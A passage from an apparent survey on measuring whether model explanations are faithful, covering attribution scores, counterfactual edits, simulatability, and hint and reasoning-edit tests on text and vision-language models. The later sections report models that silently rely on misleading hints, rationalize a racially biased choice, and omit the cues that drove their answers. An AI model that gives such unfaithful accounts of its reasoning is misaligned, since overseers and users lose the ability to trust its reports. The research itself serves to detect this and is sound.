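In Zafar and colleagues' liver example, the model's description seems to have depended on the image more than its answer did. Several researchers have developed scores for this kind of mismatch. They estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the label and to the explanation, then compare the two.

This kind of estimate is called an input attribution. It gives each word or image region a number, which is positive if that part made the output more likely and negative if it made the output less likely.

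Ambsdorf argues that a component that reliably explains how another chooses labels has to model it, so the two should draw on similar inputs. An explanation that depends on something that had no effect on the label contains irrelevant material. And if part of the input affected only the label, the explanation could mention it only by luck. In the example of the running dogs, a good attribution method would show that the label came from the word "sleeping" and the explanation from the photograph.

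### Comparing image regions

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018), Wu and Mooney applied this idea to VQA-X. Their model divides a photograph into up to 80 objects, answers the question, and then writes an explanation. To find out which objects mattered, they used a method from *Grad-CAM* (2016) that traces the score of a chosen answer back to the image. It uses gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a region's features changed slightly.

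Wu and Mooney calculated one list of contributions for the answer and another for the probability of the explanation, with one number per object in each. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

S = cos(contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

For example, suppose a photograph contains a surfer, a surfboard and a wave, and their contributions to the answer "surfing" are (0.8, 0.6, 0). An explanation about a man on a surfboard might have contributions of (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives a score of 0.96. An explanation about the waves might have contributions of (0, 0.28, 0.96), which gives a score of only 0.17. (These numbers are invented, but Wu and Mooney use a similar surfing example.)

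They used the score, S, in two ways during training. First, they discarded human explanations that scored below 0.3, since these gave reasons that the model had apparently not used. About 30% of the human explanations in the training set could not be traced back to the objects behind the answer. Second, they added a penalty of 1 − S to the training objective, so that the model learned to write explanations whose attributions were similar to those of its answers.

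| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 random human explanations | 0.38 |
| 15,000 filtered human explanations | 0.45 |
| Filtered explanations and the penalty | 0.56 |

Wu and Mooney describe these improvements as 7% and a further 11%. They are differences of 0.07 and 0.11 in the score, or relative increases of about 18% and 24%.

The second improvement is hard to interpret because the penalty trains the model on the same score that the researchers then report. A model could learn to make the two lists of contributions agree without its sentences describing the answer any better. Wu and Mooney partly address this with LIME, a different attribution method, which hides objects at random and records how the answer changes. They measured how closely the objects LIME identified resembled those mentioned in the explanation. With two objects per photograph, this score rose from 0.60 to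 0.65 with filtering and to 0.71 with the penalty. The gain therefore extends beyond the score used in training, though it is smaller on the second test.

The training also didn't make the explanations less like the human references. With 15,000 explanations, the CIDEr score rose from 83.4 to 86.7. Training on all 29,000 unfiltered explanations gave a higher CIDEr score of 88.8 but a slightly lower BLEU score.

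### Did anyone reproduce the gains?

Ambsdorf writes that Wu and Mooney also reported better answers and explanations, and that Kayser and colleagues could not reproduce this. That is misleading because Wu and Mooney froze the answering component before they trained the explanation component. The faithfulness training therefore could not have changed the answers' accuracy, and they don't claim that it did.

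Kayser and colleagues had no access to the original code and rebuilt the model for *e-ViL* from the paper, in contact with its first author. They didn't attempt a full reproduction. The penalty didn't improve performance in their version, and they found the filter difficult to reproduce from its description. The printed formula may be one reason. It multiplies the threshold of 0.3 by the larger of 1 and 0.02 times the iteration number. If an iteration is a single training step, the threshold would exceed 1 after 167 steps, and the filter would reject every explanation.

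The benchmark therefore includes only the base version of the model, without the filter or the penalty. It is still called FME, for "Faithful Multimodal Explanations", but we can't tell from its human ratings whether the faithfulness training works. Kayser and colleagues don't report the faithfulness score either, so their work doesn't test the rise from 0.38 to 0.56.

### Adding the words

Wu and Mooney compared only how the image contributed to the label and the explanation. This would miss cases where the model based its label on the wording of the hypothesis, a common problem in e-SNLI-VE. Ambsdorf extended the comparison to the text and replaced Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients.

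The reason for the replacement is that a gradient can be zero even for an important input. Suppose that a model's confidence in "tennis" equals the amount of evidence for a racket, up to a maximum of 1, and that a photograph provides 2 units of evidence. Changing the evidence slightly would leave the confidence at 1, so the gradient is zero, although removing the racket would reduce the confidence to zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one:

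Contribution of part i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient between b and x

Here x is the real input and b is the blank one. In the racket example, the average gradient is 0.5 and the evidence increases by 2, so the contribution is 1, which is exactly how much the racket raised the confidence.

An explanation has many words, so Ambsdorf calculated the contributions to each generated token and added them up. The first of the three resulting metrics, Attribution-Similarity, takes the cosine between the answer's contributions and the explanation's, separately for the text and the image. It converts each cosine to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the two:

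Attribution-Similarity = ½ × [(1 + cos_text) / 2 + (1 + cos_image) / 2]

A score of 0.5 may look like moderate agreement, but it means that the average cosine is zero.

The other two metrics test whether the inputs behind the explanation also matter to the label. Let p be the model's confidence in its label, and let the "top k%" be the words or image features that contributed most to the explanation. Ambsdorf used values of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for k and averaged the results:

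NLE-Comprehensiveness = average of [p(full input) − p(input without the top k%)]

NLE-Sufficiency = average of [p(full input) − p(top k% alone)]

For example, suppose the model's confidence in "contradiction" is 0.9. If removing the explanation's most important inputs lowers this to 0.3, the drop of 0.6 counts towards comprehensiveness. If keeping only those inputs lowers it to 0.8, the drop of 0.1 counts towards sufficiency. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

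Both can be low if the input contains redundant evidence. A tennis racket may be enough to identify the sport, and so may the net. Removing the racket then barely affects the answer, even though the model used the racket and the explanation names it.

### What happened when the explanation component got less input

Ambsdorf tested the metrics on the full e-UG model and on versions retrained with less input. The explanation component normally receives features from the answering component, along with the text of the answer and of the question or hypothesis. The text is redundant because the features already contain information about it. Ambsdorf expected that removing the text would make the explanations more faithful, since they would have to draw on the features that led to the answer.

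The table shows the average cosines, converted back from Ambsdorf's scale:

| Input to the explanation component | e-SNLI-VE, text | e-SNLI-VE, image | VQA-X, text | VQA-X, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question or hypothesis, answer | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Features and answer | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
| Features and question or hypothesis | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Features only | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
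| Question or hypothesis and answer | −0.10 | – | 0.20 | – |

For the text input in e-SNLI-VE, the results match the prediction. The cosine rose from 0.05 to 0.29 as the redundant text disappeared, and it was lowest for the version without features from the answering component. The features-only version had a BERTScore of 81.61, almost the same as the full model's. If the attributions are right, two sets of explanations can have nearly the same BERTScore but differ considerably in how well they match the evidence behind the label.

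The other columns are much less encouraging. The image cosine on e-SNLI-VE was near zero for every version. Ambsdorf suggests either that the image had so little influence on most of the generated words that its contributions were largely noise, or that the two components used different features of the image. On VQA-X, removing the extra text lowered the text cosine. Two of the three reduced versions had a slightly higher image cosine than the full model, but the combined score was lower for all three.

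Even the improvement on e-SNLI-VE could come from how the components are connected. When the explanation component receives only features, all its information about the hypothesis passes through the answering component. This shared path alone could make the two sets of contributions more alike, even if the generated explanations don't describe the decision more accurately.

Which version is best also depends on the metric. Compared with the full model, the features-only version had a better Attribution-Similarity score for text on e-SNLI-VE but worse comprehensiveness (0.386 against 0.461). The version without features, which Ambsdorf expected to be the least faithful, had the best text sufficiency on both datasets. Across individual e-SNLI-VE items, the correlations between Attribution-Similarity and the other two metrics were all between −0.14 and 0.14. At most one of the three metrics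 could be a good measure of faithfulness on its own, and these results don't establish which one, if any.

Some individual examples are easier to interpret. e-UG answered "no" to a question about protective gear and explained "he is skateboarding". The skateboarder's features counted against the answer but in favour of the explanation, so the image score was only 0.03 out of 1. The low score seems right, because skateboarding is a poor reason to conclude that someone isn't wearing protective gear.

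At the other extreme, an answer of "snowboarding" had an image score of 0.97, because the answer and its explanation both depended on the snowboarder. But the explanation also mentioned snow, even though the snowy surroundings had contributed almost nothing to the explanation. The model may have learned that snowboards and snow go together. An explanation can therefore score high even when one of its details came from general knowledge, especially if most of the sentence draws on the right object.

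### Measuring the shares of text and image

The tests so far involve small models built to answer and explain separately. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) studies newer models that write both in the same way, one token at a time. Parcalabescu and Frank used MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP, two measures they had developed earlier for other kinds of models.

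Both measures use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players who worked together. Here the players are parts of the input, and the reward is the probability of an output. The method adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one raises or lowers the probability when it arrives:

φ_j = average of [p(S and j) − p(S)]

S stands for the parts already present when part j arrives. Suppose the model gives "contradiction" these probabilities for the photograph of the dogs:

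| Available input | Probability of "contradiction" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| Photograph | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The hypothesis adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. The photograph adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its value is 0.125. MM-SHAP expresses these values as shares of their sum, so the text share is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.125), or 77%, and the image share is 23%.

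MM-SHAP gives each text token and image patch a value, then adds up these values, ignoring their signs. For an output with several tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank first divide the contributions to each output token by their total size, then average over the output tokens. This stops one output token from dominating the average just because its probability changed a lot.

CC-SHAP compares the contributions part by part. It is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the answer and those to the explanation, with the signs kept:

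CC-SHAP = cos(contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

Here is an invented example with four parts:

| Part of the input | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The word "dogs" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The word "sleeping" | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Image patch showing the dogs | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Image patch showing grass | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The text share is 85% for the answer and 50% for the explanation. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives 0.28. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths 0.765 and 0.548, so CC-SHAP is 0.28 / (0.765 × 0.548), or about 0.67.

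If "sleeping" had contributed −0.30 to the explanation instead, the text share would still be 50%, but CC-SHAP would fall to −0.41. CC-SHAP can be negative only if some parts push the answer and the explanation in opposite directions. If the answer depended only on the text and the explanation only on the image, the score would be zero.

### Answers from text, explanations from the image

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with 7 billion parameters each on VQA and VALSE. VQA consists of open questions about photographs. In VALSE, the model chooses between a correct caption and one with a small phrase changed, such as "There are people in the picture" and "There are no people in the picture". After each answer, they asked the model to explain how it had reached that answer.

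| Model | Text share of answers, VQA | Text share of explanations, VQA | CC-SHAP, VQA | CC-SHAP, VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the VQA answers. Across all the tasks, its share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that made little use of the image when choosing an answer would use it more when explaining that answer.

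The explanation may be a rationalization. Suppose a model answers "two" because that is a common answer to questions beginning "How many". A faithful explanation would mention the wording of the question. If the model instead finds two objects in the photograph and describes them, its explanation will depend more on the image than its answer did.

A less worrying possibility is that explanations simply contain more visual detail. Asked "Where is the horse?", BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. Its explanation mentioned a rider, a buggy, several cars and traffic lights, and the image share rose to 36%. A model needs the image to list these things even if it chose its answer by finding the horse. (The explanation also placed the horse on a city street, so it wasn't a very good defence of the answer.)

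The CC-SHAP results don't show which possibility is right, partly because they depend on the task. Three of the four models had negative scores on VALSE, but three of the four had positive scores on VQA. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the negative scores partly to the greater use of the image in explanations. That shift can lower the score towards zero, but the score can't become negative unless some contributions have opposite signs. The format may also matter, because the answer in VALSE is just the letter A or B and may depend on parts of the prompt that have little to do with the words of an explanation.

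Asking the models to reason before answering didn't solve the problem. CC-SHAP on VQA fell from 0.22 to 0.11 for BakLLaVA and from 0.43 to 0.34 for mPLUG-Owl3, and it changed by no more than 0.02 for the other two models.

### Does a 96% text share mean that the image hardly mattered?

The text can get most of the credit even when the answer depends heavily on the image, so a text share of 96% doesn't show that the model nearly ignored the image. Suppose the question is "What sport are they playing?" and the probability of "tennis" is 0 without the question (with or without the photograph), 0.2 with the question alone, and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values are 0.55 for the text and 0.35 for the image, so the text share is 61%, even though adding the photograph to the question raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The text gets so much credit because the model wouldn't name a sport at all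 without the question.

When matching captions to images from the MSCOCO collection, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose the right caption for all 100 photographs, and its text share was 96%. Unless the wrong captions were recognisable from their wording, the model must have relied on the photographs.

Comparing the shares for a model's answers and explanations is safer than interpreting either share alone, because parts of the same prompt contribute to both. But answers and explanations are different kinds of output, so their shares could differ even in a perfectly faithful model.

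These results also do not apply directly to the fine-tuned models in e-SNLI-VE studies. The researchers prompted four general-purpose models for explanations, none of which had been fine-tuned to imitate reference explanations. Fine-tuning could change the results in either direction. It might teach a model to use the photograph when choosing a label, or to write stock sentences based on the hypothesis.

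Running CC-SHAP on Pitta and colleagues' fine-tuned model would help determine whether its labels and explanations depend on the same parts of the input, but it would be slow. Parcalabescu and Frank needed about 7 minutes per example for the faster models and 25 for the LLaVA-NeXT models. At those speeds, the 14,740 test items in e-SNLI-VE would take 72 to 256 days on one graphics card, and a sample of 300 would take about 1.5 to 5.2 days.

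### How reliable are the attributions?

Because the method takes so much computation, Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples from each dataset or VALSE category. The negative VALSE scores are probably not due to chance, because each of the three models scored below zero in all eleven categories. But the scores average only −0.04 to −0.06, so they are better described as no agreement than as disagreement.

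Sampling also affects the contributions. An input with 36 image patches and 36 text tokens has 2^72 combinations of parts, or about 5 billion trillion. The researchers follow the common practice of sampling 2n + 1 combinations for n parts, which is 145 here. Random errors in the contributions usually pull a cosine towards zero, so they could produce a low CC-SHAP score even if the answer and explanation depend on the same inputs, but they are less likely to produce a high one.

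The choice of explanation adds further noise. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) measured the agreement between answers and explanations in text-only Llama models, sampling five explanations each time. In one test on science questions, the average score was 12.0 out of 100, but −1.9 for the least consistent of the five explanations and 25.7 for the most consistent. Training the model for consistency raised the average only to about 15. A single explanation can therefore be very misleading about how consistent a model is.

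Attribution methods also need a definition of an absent input. Integrated Gradients compares the real input with a blank one, often a black image. If it is applied directly to pixels with a black image as the blank, black pixels get a contribution of exactly zero because they are the same in both images, even when the question is about a black dog. Computing Shapley values requires running the model on inputs with missing words and patches, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

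The results are hard to check because nobody knows how much each part of the input truly contributed. *Grad-CAM* compares its heatmaps with records of where people looked when answering 1,374 questions. Wu and Mooney report that the regions their model highlighted were closer to people's choices than those of an earlier model. These comparisons can show whether a heatmap looks sensible to people, but not whether it is faithful, and similarity to a human reference has the same limit for text explanations. Ambsdorf notes that the accuracy of attribution methods is still debated.

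Researchers still use these measures despite their problems. For instance, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* uses CC-SHAP to study whether compressing text-only models affects their explanations. CC-SHAP is attractive partly because it doesn't edit the prompt, so researchers don't have to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, as they do with tests that edit it.

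### Can the same inputs lead to different reasoning?

An explanation can depend on exactly the same parts of the input as the label and still be unfaithful. Attributions can't rule this out, because even perfect ones show only which parts mattered, not what the model did with them.

Ambsdorf illustrates this with two simple models that each receive a pair of numbers. One outputs the second number. The other outputs −1 if the second number is zero and 1 otherwise. Given the pair (12, 3), they output 3 and 1. Both depend only on the second number, so their attributions are identical, but they perform different calculations, so an accurate description of one would be false of the other.

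The same thing could happen with the dogs. One part of a model might output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", while another might use the same word to generate an explanation that the dogs cannot be asleep because they are running. The label and the explanation would both depend on "sleeping", but the explanation would describe a comparison with the photograph that played no part in the choice of label. CC-SHAP also wouldn't account for what the explanation claims. If a model drew on the same inputs to generate "the dogs are running" and "the dogs are not running", both explanations would get the same score.

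Ambsdorf accepts that similar attributions are not sufficient for faithfulness, but argues that they are good evidence of it if they persist across many complicated tasks. On this view, it would be hard for an explanation component to track the important inputs so consistently without modelling how the answering component uses them.

That argument is weaker for a dataset with strong textual shortcuts. In e-SNLI-VE, the same few words in a hypothesis can suggest both a label and a stock explanation. One component could learn which words go with "contradiction", while the other learned to insert those words into "someone cannot do one thing while doing another". Their text attributions might then agree across thousands of items, even though every explanation described a conflict with a photograph that neither component had used. Ambsdorf's version of e-UG without image features had a text cosine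 of −0.10 on e-SNLI-VE, so such agreement isn't inevitable. On VQA-X, however, it reached 0.20, higher than all three versions that had the answering component's features but lacked some of the redundant text.

Low similarity also doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is unfaithful. Current versions of these scores include words such as "the" and "because", which don't need support from any particular part of the input. A faithful explanation may also need to use details that had little effect on the label, to make clear which dog or player it is about. Faithfulness requires similar attributions only if the comparison leaves out such differences, and none of these methods can yet do that reliably.

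## What happens to the explanation when the input is changed?

Attributions only estimate what a model relied on. A more direct approach is to change the input, run the model again, and compare the new label and explanation with the old ones. If adding a word changes the label, we might expect a faithful explanation to mention that word.

Researchers developed most of these tests for text. They have applied some to models fine-tuned on human explanations and others to general-purpose models prompted to give reasons, and results from one kind of model may not hold for the other.

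### Inserting a phrase

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested T5, a text-only language model that they had fine-tuned on human explanations, including those in e-SNLI. They trained a second model to change T5's label by inserting a word or short phrase into the input. If the label changes but the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, the explanation fails this counterfactual test.

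In one item, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral". When the researchers added "blue" before "suit", the model correctly switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color even though adding it changed the label.

For each input, the researchers tried up to 16 insertions from the trained model and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. On e-SNLI, at least one insertion changed the label for 61% to 67% of inputs, depending on the T5 setup. For 31% to 37% of all inputs, they found an insertion that both changed the label and made the explanation fail.

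These percentages rise with the number of insertions tried, because an input counts as a failure if any one insertion works. If each insertion had an independent 2% chance of exposing a failure, 16 attempts would find one for 28% of inputs and 100 attempts for 87%. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful. Studies also differ in how they search. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses GPT to write 20 insertions per input.

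Searching for the inserted word is also a crude check, because a model can pass by copying the hypothesis into its explanation. In all four versions of T5, the e-SNLI explanations left out random words more often (54% to 60% of the time) than words from the trained model (41% to 53%). Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random words are rarer in the dataset. If so, whether an explanation mentions a word depends partly on how common the word is in the dataset, not only on whether it influenced the label.

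A second test builds a new input from the explanation. T5 labelled one item "neutral" and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. T5 labelled this pair "entailment", so the explanation did not lead to the label it was supposed to support. The researchers could build such inputs for only 39% to 45% of e-SNLI items, and 17% to 24% of those failed the test. For visual entailment, the new premise would have to be a picture.

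### Editing a photograph

The counterfactual test is easier to adapt to images. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a ladder beside a house, and the hypothesis is "The man is at work." A model answers "neutral", since he could be painting his own house. A researcher then edits the photograph to put the man in a safety vest with a company logo, and the model's label changes to "entailment".

A faithful explanation would be "The man is wearing a company's safety vest," while an unfaithful one might be "The man is on a ladder, so he is working." The ladder was already there when the model answered "neutral", so it can't by itself explain why the label changed. But the ladder explanation is true of the photograph, many people would accept it, and it would get a high BERTScore if the reference mentioned the ladder.

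The researcher would need to rule out that the editing itself changed the label, perhaps by leaving a blurred edge around the man. They could make an edit of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as changing the colour of his trousers, and check that the label stays the same. A person would also have to read the explanations, because an explanation such as "He is dressed for the job" refers to the vest without naming it.

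This test can't detect a model whose label never changes. If the researcher replaced the running dogs in the image with sleeping ones, the model that labels "The dogs are sleeping" a contradiction because of the word "sleeping" would give the same label, and the test would record nothing. To detect this model, the researcher would have to edit whatever the explanation cites and count an unchanged label as a failure.

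### Adding noise and hiding words

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) also fine-tuned T5 on human explanations, and developed two tests of whether the model's labels and explanations are connected.

The robustness equivalence test adds increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors that represent the input. A model passes if its labels and explanations break down at about the same noise level. When asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, T5 answered "have fun" and gave sensible explanations up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, the answer was garbled and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The overall pattern was similar on all three datasets, so T5 passed.

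The feature-importance agreement test uses gradients to find the words that matter most to the label. The researchers hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words, retrained the model, and checked whether this hurt its explanations more than hiding random words did. They then did the reverse, hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation and measuring label accuracy. A model passes if, in at least one direction, hiding the important words has a notably different effect from hiding random ones. T5 passed this test too.

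Both tests are easy to pass, because heavy noise would ruin the label and the explanation even if two unconnected parts of the model produced them. Hiding a word that both parts needed might do the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as checking necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness. The base version of T5, fine-tuned on e-SNLI, passed both, but in the later study it failed the counterfactual test on about a third of inputs.

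### Explanations that contradict each other

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) keep the premise fixed and search for a new hypothesis that leads a model to generate an explanation incompatible with its earlier one. They found many contradictory pairs in a text-only model trained on human explanations. A visual equivalent would be two explanations for the same image, one relying on a dog being present and the other on there being no dog.

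When two explanations contradict each other, at least one must be false, but both could be faithful. Camburu makes this point in a thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Suppose a model detects a dog in a photograph when the question mentions barking, but misses it when the question is about a cat. Its two explanations would contradict each other because its decisions rested on contradictory readings of the photograph.

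Finding no contradictions isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. The search may have missed some, and a model's explanations of its decisions could be consistent but false.

### Predicting the label from the explanation

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's label:

Simulatability = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

The observers were originally people, but researchers can automate the measure by training one model to predict labels from inputs and explanations and another to predict them from inputs alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that earlier work found a moderate to high correlation between automated and human scores.

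An explanation can get a high score by revealing the label. An observer can infer the label "contradiction" from "The sentence is false", even though that explanation gives no reason for it. Explanations that don't state the label often still reveal it through their wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to predict e-SNLI labels from the human explanations, without the premise or hypothesis, and it was right 97.7% of the time.

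In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) correct for this by splitting the items into two groups, according to whether the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone. They calculate simulatability within each group and average the two results. Suppose the explanations reveal the label for 80 of 100 items, and raise the observer's accuracy on those items from 70% to 100%. On the other 20, accuracy stays at 70%. Ordinary simulatability would be 24 percentage points, but the adjusted score would be the average of 30 and 0, or 15.

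The score also depends on which label the observer has to predict. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the correct label rather than the model's own, and called the result rationale quality. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 7.8 points, while T5's lowered it by 0.9. This measure can give faithful explanations a low score, because when T5 chose the wrong label, an explanation that accurately conveyed its choice would have led the observer towards the wrong answer.

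Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) introduced a similar measure for vision-language models in *NLX-GPT*. Their model, NLX-GPT, is fine-tuned on human explanations and writes its answer and explanation as a single text. They argue that this connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer, but a large model could still learn the two tasks separately within one network.

The explain-predict measure tests whether a text-only model, DistilBERT, can predict the answer from the question and the explanation. For instance, it should predict "giraffe" from "it has a long neck and black spots". DistilBERT was right 77.8% of the time with NLX-GPT's explanations on VQA-X and 73.4% on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 86.4% and 93.1% with human explanations. The measure doesn't correct for leakage, so an explanation that states the answer, such as "because it is a giraffe", would do even better.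 It also doesn't subtract what DistilBERT could have guessed from the question alone.

Sammani and colleagues also developed a "retrieval-based attack", which is closer to an intervention. It keeps the question or hypothesis fixed, runs the model on several images that match it, and measures how similar the explanations are. With five images, the average similarity was 48 out of 100 on VQA-X and 67 on e-SNLI-VE. When they kept the image fixed and varied the text, the scores were 45 and 40. So on e-SNLI-VE, changing the image changed the explanations much less than changing the hypothesis did. This is consistent with Ambsdorf's finding that removing image features barely lowered the BERTScore of e-UG's explanations.

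However, similar explanations can be appropriate for similar images. If the question is "Is this a healthy meal?" and all five images show salads, the model should probably give the same reason five times. The score also doesn't account for whether the answers changed.

### Hints and damaged reasoning

The next two tests come from studies of text-only models that were not fine-tuned to imitate reference explanations. In both tests, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers counts as the explanation.

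In *Language Models Don’t Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One cue was the sentence "I think the answer is A but I'm curious to hear what you think", with the suggested letter chosen at random. Another was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. A model passes the test if it either ignores the cue or acknowledges its influence. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

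The researchers also changed evidence that the explanations did mention. In one story, a Black man asks about prices while a white woman fidgets with her pockets, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-3.5 chose the man, explaining that he had asked about prices. When the researchers swapped the two behaviours, it chose the man again, this time citing his fidgeting. Neither explanation mentioned that race might have influenced the answer.

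*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses this set of 2,592 questions but replaces the descriptions of the people with neutral labels such as "Person 1", because the model that generated the edits often mixed up the people. Automated edits can therefore introduce errors.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and cut short the model's written reasoning, inserted a mistake into it, replaced it with dots, or paraphrased it. If the answer depends on the content of the reasoning, the first three changes should often change the answer, while a paraphrase should not. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions.

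An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. A model may answer an easy question without needing to write anything down, and then accurately describe what it did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful. Their test also doesn't work on models such as OFA-X and NLX-GPT, which write the answer first, because changing the text after an answer can't affect it.

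### What happened with vision-language models

Parcalabescu and Frank ran these edit-based tests on three of the general-purpose models they had tested with CC-SHAP. On questions with free-form answers, most of the scores were too extreme to be useful. All three models scored 99% or 100% when the researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler, and 0% when they paraphrased it. In the hint test, the two LLaVA-NeXT models scored 0% and BakLLaVA scored 9% to 14%. Only the counterfactual test gave less extreme scores, from 27% to 42%.

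The likely reason is that almost any edit to the input changes the wording of a free-form answer. Tests therefore give scores near 100% if they treat a changed answer as a good sign, and near 0% if they treat it as a bad one. In one case, BakLLaVA was asked where a horse was and answered the sidewalk, but adding the phrase "trial and error" to the input changed its answer to a city intersection. It is hard to tell whether this is a different answer or a better description of the same place, let alone why that phrase made a difference.

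Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because it is obvious whether the answer changed. But the results on VALSE, where models choose between two captions, reveal another one. The table shows how often the answers changed, worked out from Parcalabescu and Frank's scores:

| Change to the reasoning | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 36% | 45% | 51% |
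| Mistake added | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Replaced with filler | 37% | 43% | 52% |
| Paraphrased | 37% | 43% | 52% |

Paraphrasing the reasoning changed the answers as often as replacing it with meaningless filler did. If the models had been following the content of their reasoning, the paraphrases should have changed far fewer answers. Perhaps the models were reacting to the change in format, or their answers were unstable anyway. Either way, a changed answer on these questions is not good evidence that the model used its reasoning.

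Parcalabescu and Frank call all of these self-consistency tests, a term they proposed in an earlier paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that the tests compare a model's outputs before and after an edit without examining the computation that produced them.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the hint test to vision-language models that reason before answering. They used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each question appeared once with a cue favouring the correct answer and once with the same kind of cue favouring the wrong one. They analysed only cues with a statistically significant effect on accuracy. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the reasoning named the cue as a reason for the answer.

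Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint or asterisks around one option. Others were in the image, such as a hint printed on the photograph or a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, acknowledged text cues more often than image cues, and rarely or never acknowledged the thicker box. The other models almost never acknowledged any cue. One of these was Llama 3.2 Vision, the model that Pitta and colleagues fine-tuned, but it was tested here without that fine-tuning.

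Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem like reasonable evidence. When classifying birds as water or land birds, all the models sometimes acknowledged using the background. When predicting whether celebrities had blond hair, none acknowledged using gender, although many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer their suggestion only as a hypothesis and say they have no theory to explain the difference.

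Sometimes the reasoning revealed a problem without mentioning the cue. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such abrupt reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning sign. But they were less common with image cues, which the models were also less likely to mention.

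Anthropic ran a similar test on text and reported in April 2025 that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. All of these models are old as of the end of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Does a faithful explanation have to mention the cue?

A single sentence can't list everything that influenced a label. Atanasova and colleagues accept that an explanation may omit the inserted word and still be faithful because it reports other factors. An insertion can also affect the label indirectly, by making the model rely more on something already in the input. In the photograph of the man on the ladder, the vest might have led the model to treat the ladder as work equipment, and "The man is on a ladder" would then be part of the true reason.

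A single omission is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness, but omitting a cue from 425 of 426 explanations is much stronger evidence when that cue regularly changes the answer. Anyone who relied on those explanations would expect the model to give the same answer without the cue, and would often be wrong. The drug-buyer story is worse still, because GPT-3.5 both left something out and cited whichever behaviour happened to belong to the man.

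Fine-tuned models may also omit cues because of the reference explanations they are trained to imitate. These references explain why a label is correct, so they would not normally mention a hint or a thick box. A model that copies their style will probably leave out such cues whether or not they affected its label. Its explanation would still mislead anyone who took it as an account of how the model chose that label.

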